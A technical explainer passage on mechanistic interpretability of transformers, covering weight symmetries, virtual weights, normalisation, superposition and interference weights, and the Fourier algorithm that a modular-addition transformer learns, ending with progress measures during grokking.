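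The same cancellation works for any invertible matrix $G$ between two linear layers, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a transformer without normalisation, the change must be made in every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. It preserves the stream's additions because $G(a+b)=Ga+Gb$. For a stream of width 128, $G$ has 16,384 entries, and almost any choice of them gives a new set of weights for the same function.

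Attention heads have a similar freedom. A head's value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ affect the result only through their product, and its query and key matrices affect its attention only through theirs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats these products as the standard description of a head.

### Why ReLU neurons are different

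A hidden layer with ReLU does not allow this freedom. Suppose two inputs give a pair of neurons the values (1, −2) and (−1, −1) before ReLU. After ReLU these become (1, 0) and (0, 0), so later layers still receive different values for the two inputs. If we apply the matrix $G$ from above before ReLU, the values become (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). No adjustment to the next matrix can recover the difference.

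For ReLU, the only changes that a later matrix can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) derive this and the corresponding results for other activation functions in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They also tested it on a small image classifier by transforming one layer's weights, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

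A ReLU neuron therefore remains the same unit in every version of the weights that these changes can produce. It may move to another place in the list, or its input weights may double while its output weights halve, but it doesn't mix with other neurons. For many networks, no other versions exist. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering and positive rescaling. They also constructed settings where other weight changes preserve the function even though no neuron can be removed, so the result doesn't cover every trained network.

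There is some evidence that activation functions affect what people can interpret. Earlier research had found that single neurons in image models were easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared in layers without an activation function on their output. The residual stream also has no activation function, which is a reason not to expect much from studying its entries one at a time.

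### Virtual weights and paths

Changing the coordinates leaves the product $RW$ unchanged, so its entries have a fixed meaning. The entry 1 in its top row is the effect of unit 2 on unit 3. Elhage and colleagues call these entries virtual weights. They connect any two components that communicate through the stream, even ones many layers apart.

Multiplying out the whole transformer in this way turns it into a sum of paths from input to output. In a one-layer model, the logits are

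$$W_UW_E\,t+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_j\,W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\,t_j+W_UW_{\text{out}}\,m$$

where $m$ stands for the activations of the MLP neurons. The matrix $W_UW_E$ is the direct path from the current token to the next one. It has one entry for each pair of tokens, and it can learn, for instance, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The matrix $W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E$ describes how a token changes the prediction when head $h$ attends to it. $W_UW_{\text{out}}$ connects each neuron to the logits, a product that proved useful for the addition transformer.

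Elhage and colleagues used these products to explain some mistakes in small attention-only models. One head can make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". But the weights that determine where the head attends are separate from those that determine its effect on the output, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

The products are readable because their rows and columns correspond to tokens, but they are enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single head's matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer attention-only model in this form to understanding a large database, because a person can tell what any entry does but can't hold all of them in mind.

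In a deeper model, many virtual weights start or end at a component in the middle, so researchers can't label both ends with tokens. They need other meaningful units, usually called features, which are properties of the text that the model represents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes attention heads in terms of features. For example, a head that copies information from the previous token would map the feature "this token is X" to the feature "the previous token was X".

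### Attention depends on the rest of the text

The formula above treats the attention shares $A^h_j$ as given, but the model computes them for each text. Each head scores the earlier tokens using fixed products of weights, then uses softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token's share therefore depends on what else is in the text.

If a head gives one token a score of 2 and another a score of 0, the first token receives 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 4 appears, the first token's share falls to 12%, although its score is still 2. A token's entry in the table of scores is therefore not enough to determine how much attention it will get.

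Elhage and colleagues deal with this by running the model once on a text, recording the attention shares, and holding them fixed. An attention-only model then becomes linear, and its output is the sum of the contributions from its paths. However, the resulting description covers the model's behavior on only that text. The MLP causes a similar difficulty because ReLU switches neurons on and off depending on the input. Fixed virtual weights can therefore describe the paths into and out of a neuron, but not through it.

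### Normalisation

Most transformers also normalise the stream each time a layer reads from it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, then does nearly the same. Both then usually multiply each entry by a learned number called a gain.

Because RMSNorm divides by the stream's root mean square, a path through it is not a fixed product of matrices. If the stream holds (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and RMSNorm turns the 3 into 0.85. If another component raises the second entry to 12, the same 3 becomes 0.34. The strength of one path therefore depends on everything else in the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, the rest of LayerNorm can be merged into the neighbouring weights, leaving a division that rescales all the paths through it by a common factor. This factor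 varies with the input and from layer to layer, so paths through different layers are hard to compare.

Normalisation also limits how the coordinates can be changed. Stretching the stream in one direction changes its root mean square, but rotating or reflecting it does not. Theus and colleagues show that a transformer with RMSNorm can be rotated freely once the gains are merged into the next matrices, and that LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm. If the gains are kept separate, far fewer changes are possible, because rotation would mix entries with different gains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that when no two coordinates have the same gains, the only changes left are reordering the entries and flipping their signs. The two results don't conflict, because the first treats the gains as part of the neighbouring weights and the second does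 not.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried such a rotation on a trained language model that used RMSNorm with a single gain. They multiplied every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. Nearly every weight changed, but the loss of about 3.02 changed only slightly, by less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points.

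This experiment shows that the function doesn't depend on the coordinates, but training can still favour some of them. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 entries with unusually large values. If training favoured no coordinates, large values should be spread over many entries. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could be the cause. Rotating the weights before training and undoing the rotation afterwards gives the same model with plain gradient descent, but a different one with Adam. So an unusually large value in the stream may be a by-product of the training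 algorithm rather than part of the method the model uses.

The choice of coordinates also makes models harder to compare. Theus and colleagues took pairs of separately trained transformers, including GPT-2 language models, and aligned them by rotating the residual stream and matching up neurons and heads. They could then blend the two models' weights with little or no increase in loss, which often wasn't possible by matching neurons alone. Some of the apparent difference between the models was therefore only a difference in coordinates.

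### More features than dimensions

Virtual weights solve the problem of coordinates, but they are still hard to read because neurons have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have already written to the stream.

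The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Suppose five features share a two-dimensional residual stream, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle. Small trained networks sometimes learn this arrangement, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If the network reads each feature along the direction in which it was written, the virtual weight from a feature to itself is 1. The weight is 0.309 to each of its two neighbours and −0.809 to each of the other two features.

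The network in this example only has to copy the five features, so the ideal weights between different features would be zero. The values 0.309 and −0.809 are interference weights, which exist because five directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions.

ReLU can hide the interference if few features are active at once. Suppose the network subtracts 0.309 from each reading and then applies ReLU. With one feature active at strength 1, the output is 0.691 for that feature and zero for the others. But if two features that are not neighbours are active, each has a value of 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU sets to zero. The feature between them has a value of 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, so it appears in the output although it was absent from the input. If such pairs are rare, these errors may be acceptable in exchange for representing five features.

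Olah and colleagues, who describe their note as very preliminary, trained small networks of this kind to see whether interference could be recognised. They first compared two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, trained from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a harder example with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the features also had to affect one another. In this example, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two.

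### Finding interference in a trained transformer

In these toy networks, the researchers already knew which connections were supposed to exist. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on English text and code. It had one layer, a stream of width 256, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters in total. They left out normalisation, so every path outside the attention shares and the MLP was exactly a fixed product of matrices.

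The MLP neurons were not good endpoints for virtual weights, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider substitute trained to reproduce the MLP's output using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. The transcoder isn't perfect, so they added its error back separately. They then multiplied out all the connections between the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 text positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 logits:

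| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, in the four heads | 104.9 million |

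The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. These weights can't all vary independently, because they come from the same 2.9 million numbers.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads in pieces. After the piece "IN", it correctly predicts "E". None of the three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly.

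The largest direct virtual weight goes from the token "IN" to the token "utions", a pair that never occurs in the training data. Whenever the weight has any effect, it takes probability away from the correct next token. Someone who read the model by looking for its largest weights would find this one first.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

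$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the activation of the unit where the weight starts, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. A large weight scores low if its target is almost never plausible when its source is active. When $s=1$, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 gives about 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 gives 0.08, 100 times as much.

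Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive if the weight was helping and negative if it was harmful. This is the more direct test, but it takes a lot of computation. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so even the sign of its helpfulness takes a lot of text to establish. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight using about 537 million tokens. To estimate helpfulness across the whole model, they used random samples of weights and a billion tokens.

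The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". In a ranking of the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top entries were plausible upper-case continuations.

Large weights are misleading for some features but not for others. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and re-ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

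In another case, reading the direct weights gave the wrong idea of how a feature works. The feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights mostly don't matter, because position information that reaches the feature through attention nearly cancels them. The weights with the most effect are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention to nearby code pushes the feature towards activating on any whitespace, and the negative weights prevent this on tokens other than line breaks.

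In a sample of 1,111 weights, those with the highest effectiveness were all helpful. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and those at the bottom had almost no effect on the loss. We would expect this from training, which puts strong pressure on a harmful weight with large effects and little pressure on one whose effects hardly reach the output.

### How many weights are left?

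Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The loss on held-out text was 3.38 before they removed any.

| Removed | Left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. But even the 50 million weights in the last row are about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, hurt performance badly.

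A better way of scoring weights probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Counting only the statistically clear cases still left tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights across the model. We could keep fewer weights if we were willing to lose some useful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. These figures come from removing weights one at a time, and they warn that removing many together could have a different effect.

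They conclude that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, a model might sort tokens by language or part of speech and then apply a simple rule, such as following a token that ends a word with one that begins a word. Writing out that rule token by token would fill a table with thousands of useful entries. The Fourier transform supplied better units for modular addition. Nobody has yet found equivalent units for this language model, although other researchers are trying to decompose the weights or to train models in which most weights are zero.

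### Why the weights were not enough

Computing the virtual weights took only matrix multiplication and no text, although training the transcoder did require text. Sorting the weights into useful ones and interference also required text, because a weight's effectiveness depends on how often a token or feature is active and on which predictions are plausible at the time, and its helpfulness also depends on which token actually comes next. None of this can be read from a single virtual weight. A person might guess that "utions" doesn't follow "IN", but only from knowing English, which is also information about the data. They may have no such knowledge about a weight between two unfamiliar features.

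Measuring every connection on data becomes impractical in large models. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections, and Turner and colleagues say that, for weights that end inside the network, their two scores don't scale well to the largest models. Some substitutes take less compute, such as checking how often two features are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, researchers at Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these weights were interference, but didn't measure their effect on the loss.

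The scores also apply only to the kind of text used to compute them. A weight that has no effect on ordinary text could still matter on an unusual input that activates its source and makes its target plausible. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can quite likely ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

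## How was the algorithm of a modular-addition transformer worked out?

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It is hard to interpret for the same reasons as a language model, but small enough to run on every possible input. They worked out most of its algorithm by multiplying weight matrices together, fitting formulas to its activations and checking the formulas with ablations.

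The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of width 128, and no LayerNorm. It outputs its answer at the equals sign after the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 passes through 30% of the 12,769 pairs, with strong weight decay. Its final loss on the other pairs was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it assigned the right answer an average probability above 0.999999.

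### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

The algorithm treats each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/113$. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number moves its point a whole number of turns around the circle, back to where it started.

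The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, and it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then compares the result with each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This value is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. Nanda and colleagues named the method Fourier multiplication. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later called it the Clock algorithm, and that name is still used.

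For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with frequency 1, each step of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and the number 4 has cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809. The second gives (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588. The last step multiplies the first result by each candidate's cosine and the second by its sine, then adds the two products.

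| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(wc)$ | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| $\sin(wc)$ | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |
| −0.809 × cosine + 0.588 × sine | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The highest score goes to 2, the right answer.

Most of this is easy for a network. The embedding can store any list of 113 numbers, including a wave. In the last step, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each candidate, so they can be weights. The middle step is difficult because it multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Matrix multiplication alone can't do this, so the attention heads or the ReLU neurons have to.

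The network runs this calculation at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results, which widens the margin as it does in the two-layer networks. The table shows the value of each wave at the right answer and at answers wrong by 8 and 16, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
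| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

The transformer used only five of 56 frequencies, while Gromov's two-layer networks used every available frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that a two-layer network also switches to a handful of frequencies if it gets a trainable embedding or an extra hidden layer. They proved that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough for a reasonable margin, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They don't know why the switch happens.

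### Getting round the residual stream

Nanda and colleagues used methods that don't depend on what the stream's 128 entries stand for. They first looked for paths they could ignore. The stream carries the embeddings and the output of the attention heads past the MLP and straight to the unembedding, a route called the skip connection. Setting this route's contribution to zero left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to only 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also found that the equals sign gave less than half a percent of its attention to itself, so each head in effect divides its attention between the two numbers.

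Without the skip connection, the logits depend on the MLP's activations alone:

$$\text{logits}\approx W_UW_{\text{out}}\,m=W_L\,m$$

Here $m$ is the list of 512 neuron activations, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps them to the residual stream, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Nanda and colleagues call the product $W_L = W_U W_{\text{out}}$ the neuron-logit map. It is a table of virtual weights with one row for each answer and one column for each neuron. These weights don't depend on the coordinates used for the stream. Both ends of each weight are identifiable, because each row belongs to a known number and ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

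This doesn't work for the embedding matrix, because one side of it is the stream. For each of the 128 stream entries, the matrix holds a list of 113 weights, one for each number. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to these lists, which gives each wave a vector of 128 coefficients, and then took the length of each vector. Rotating the stream would change all 128 coefficients but not the length. Stretching the stream would change the length, but a wave missing from the embedding would still be missing.

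### Evidence from the weights

These lengths were close to zero for all but six of the 56 frequencies. Five of the six also appeared later in the network, and these are the key frequencies.

The neuron-logit map was even more regular. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform along its answers and found that they could rebuild nearly the whole table from ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency:

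$$W_L\approx\sum_k\left(\cos(w_kc)\,u_k^{T}+\sin(w_kc)\,v_k^{T}\right)$$

Each $u_k$ and $v_k$ is a list of 512 numbers, one for each neuron, and the ten lists can be treated as directions in the space of neuron activations. They contain 5,120 numbers in total, compared with 57,856 in the full table $W_L$, yet the difference between the formula and $W_L$ is less than 0.55% of the size of $W_L$. This close fit is strong evidence for the last step of the algorithm, because the formula contains exactly the $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ factors needed for the comparison with each candidate.

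The attention heads were also partly readable from the weights. A head's attention score normally depends on both the token it attends from and the token it attends to. In this network the heads always attend from the equals sign, so multiplying the embedding, key and query matrices gives each head a fixed score for each of the 113 numbers. A wave of a single frequency explained between 92% and 99% of the variance in each head's scores.

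Softmax turns the difference between the two numbers' scores into shares of attention. Nanda and colleagues found that a straight line approximated this step well, and replacing softmax with the line slightly lowered the loss. Ignoring phases, the first number's share of attention is then roughly a half plus a multiple of $\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)$.

Two of the heads, both at frequency 42, had opposite scores, so when one attended more to the first number, the other attended more to the second by about the same amount. Both wrote nearly the same information to the stream, so their combined output was close to the sum of the two numbers' waves, however they divided their attention. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

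The other two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, can multiply because each one scales the waves it reads by a share of attention that is also a wave of the same frequency. For example, multiplying $\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)$ by $\sin(wa)-\sin(wb)$ produces several terms, including $-\cos(wa)\sin(wb)-\sin(wa)\cos(wb)$, which equals $-\sin(w(a+b))$. These heads cover only two of the five key frequencies, so the ReLU neurons must do nearly all the multiplying for the other three.

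### Evidence from the activations

Nanda and colleagues ran the network on all 12,769 input pairs and recorded each neuron's activations in a 113 × 113 table. They fitted each table with a formula using one key frequency $w$. The formula had a constant, the cosine and sine of $wa$ and of $wb$, and the four products of an $a$ term and a $b$ term. It explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

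The neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, and the weights show the same grouping. For example, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 connect to the answers almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. The network appears to do a separate calculation for each frequency and combine the results only in the logits.

A single neuron's formula is a mixture, and most of its terms are not part of $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$. The network recovers these two waves by adding up many neurons with suitable weights. To check this, Nanda and colleagues took each of the ten lists they had found in the neuron-logit map and used it to weight the neurons' activations. For the cosine at frequency 14, the result was

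$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

plus smaller terms. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. Across the ten lists, a single wave in $a+b$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. This is more convincing than either kind of evidence alone, because the lists came from the weights and the activations came from running the network, and nothing in the method forced them to fit together.

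The logits are also consistent with this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues approximated all of the roughly 1.4 million logits, 113 for each pair, by a sum of five waves of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, fitting only the strength of each wave. This formula explained 95% of the variance.

### Evidence from ablations

To test whether the network depends on these waves, Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the computation and measured the loss again.

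| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ in each neuron | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

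The second and third rows are the most informative. The activations have 512 dimensions, and keeping only ten directions halved the loss. Keeping only the other 502 made the network perform worse than uniform guessing. The ten directions are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the network's performance, and the other 502 serve as a control.

Several of the changes lowered the loss, although a network with a loss below 10⁻⁶ is already almost perfect. The improvements matter mainly because they suggest that the discarded parts were noise, not a second helpful method.

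The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. A sum of waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ with positive strengths always peaks at the right answer, so any such formula would add correctly, whether or not it resembled the network. The evidence that connects this formula to the network is its 95% fit to the logits. The test with ten directions avoids this problem because it uses the network's own activations and weights.

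Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. In Rangamani's recurrent network, removing one frequency hardly affected accuracy, which is compatible with this result because the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Nanda and colleagues repeated the same kind of ablation throughout training to get their progress measures for grokking.

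### How do ReLU neurons multiply?

Nanda and colleagues read the waves in the embedding and in the neuron-logit map directly from the weights. They found the neurons' formulas by running the network on every input and fitting the coefficients. The formulas describe the neurons' outputs, but they don't explain how the weights going into a ReLU neuron produce a product of two waves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, saying that the earlier work described the MLP's inputs and outputs but left the step between them as a black box.

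A simple case shows why ReLU can multiply at all. Suppose that a neuron adds two inputs, $s$ and $t$, and that each can only be 1 or −1. The sum is 2 when both are 1, and otherwise it is 0 or −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The following formula gives the same four outputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)=\tfrac12(1+s+t+st)$$

The product $st$ appears even though the neuron only added its inputs. Waves also take values between −1 and 1, so the formula is no longer exact for them and further terms appear. The output still contains a product, as it does with the squared activation in Gromov's networks.

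McCracken and colleagues looked at the neurons' values before ReLU. In transformers and MLPs with various moduli and training settings, they found that most first-layer neurons receive a sum of two waves, one in $a$ and one in $b$, with no product of the two. Nanda and colleagues fitted the values after ReLU, and their formulas do include products. Both descriptions can be right if ReLU creates the products.

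On this account, each neuron detects pairs in one region of the circle. Suppose both of a neuron's input waves peak at 40 degrees. The neuron is most active when both numbers have angles near 40 degrees. Their sum is then near 80 degrees, and the neuron's output weights favour answers near that angle. Two numbers at 220 degrees also add to 80 degrees after a full turn. They leave this neuron inactive, but a neuron whose input waves peak at 220 degrees responds to them. This relation between input peaks and output weights is the phase rule from the two-layer networks, which He and colleagues also observed with ReLU.

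Enough neurons of this kind can do the whole task. Wang and colleagues also proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with hand-set cosine weights, but that doesn't show that the transformer works this way. Yip and colleagues went further by explaining the ReLU layer in trained transformers as a form of numerical integration, but the attention in those transformers was fixed at one half for each number.

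It is also uncertain how much multiplication the attention heads do. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with trained attention to transformers with constant attention, which can't multiply before the MLP. Zhong and colleagues had concluded that transformers with constant attention use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the inputs to the neurons were almost the same in both types. In one network with trained attention, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons that shared a frequency. We would expect this if the network simply adds the two numbers' points on the circle and the multiplication happens in the ReLU.

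If the same were true of the original network, the two heads at frequencies 35 and 52 would matter less than Nanda and colleagues thought. But the newer networks added modulo 59, had 1,024 neurons, and were trained on 90% of the pairs with far weaker weight decay. The evidence for the ten directions comes from the neurons' outputs, so it would hold wherever the products first appear.

### Do other transformers learn the same algorithm?

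Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks with the same design but different random starting points. Each had three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. So the algorithm recurs, but knowing one network's key frequencies doesn't let you predict how removing those frequencies would affect another network.

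They also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of Fourier multiplication. The formula fits some of these networks less closely. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, they identified only two key frequencies, which explained 63.9% of the variance in the logits. That network had a very low loss, so the formula must be missing much of what it computed. In networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

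In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) built a transformer of the same dimensions but limited most of its weights to −1 and 1, hoping it would learn a simpler, discrete method. Its embedding and logits again had a few prominent frequencies, but with more noise, and single-frequency formulas explained its neurons less well. Li acknowledges that this doesn't establish exactly which algorithm the network learned. Several algorithms could produce periodic weights and activations, which are only the first part of the case that Nanda and colleagues made.

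*The Discrete-Log Clock* extends the analysis to a transformer trained on modular multiplication. Earlier researchers studying this task had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. As in the two-layer multiplication networks, the waves are functions of the numbers' discrete logarithms.

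## What do progress measures computed from outputs show about training?

The test accuracy curve alone can't show when the transformer began to depend on its five key frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues repeated their frequency ablations on copies of the network saved at different epochs (passes through the training data).

### Hidden progress

The idea of a progress measure comes from work on a different task. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a list of values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. The network must learn which ones matter. If three of 50 values matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three right predicts the answer no better than chance. The error stays flat for most of training and then drops quickly.

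Training appears to progress gradually toward the right triple rather than find it by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but this never happened in a million runs. The time to success also depended much more on the initial weights than on the random choice of examples. Barak and colleagues proved that, in some networks, the first gradient already differs slightly between the values that matter and those that don't. Training amplifies this difference long before the error improves. One sign of this is that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grows gradually while the error is flat.

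Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as a number that depends on the current state of training and predicts how long training will take to succeed. They derived their measures from theory. Nanda and colleagues instead required a measure to be causally linked to the sudden jump in performance, but not to predict when the jump would happen. They derived their measures from the algorithm they had found in the trained network.

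### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues' two main measures use the same procedure:

1. Run the saved network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. For each candidate answer, this gives a 113 × 113 table of logits, with a row for each first number $a$ and a column for each second number $b$.
2. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites each table as a sum of products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$.
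3. For restricted loss, keep only the constant and the terms at the key frequencies. There are 20 such terms, because each of the five frequencies has four products of a sine or cosine in $a$ and a sine or cosine in $b$. For excluded loss, delete the key frequencies and keep everything else.
4. Transform back, and compute the loss from the edited logits. Excluded loss uses only the training pairs.

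Restricted loss measures how well the network would perform using only the key frequencies, while excluded loss measures how well it would fit the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs because they are the only ones whose answers the network could have memorised.

The method assumes that memorised answers are spread across many frequencies. An idealised case shows why this is plausible. Suppose a network memorises one answer by raising a single entry in one of the tables. This spike has a flat spectrum, so deleting 20 of the 12,769 terms removes only 0.16% of its squared size. Deleting the same 20 terms would completely remove a rule made of waves at the key frequencies.

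### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues divided their main training run into three phases, followed by a stable period. They used "circuit" to mean the part of the network that carries out the Fourier algorithm.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
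| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Concentration of the weights on a few frequencies | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

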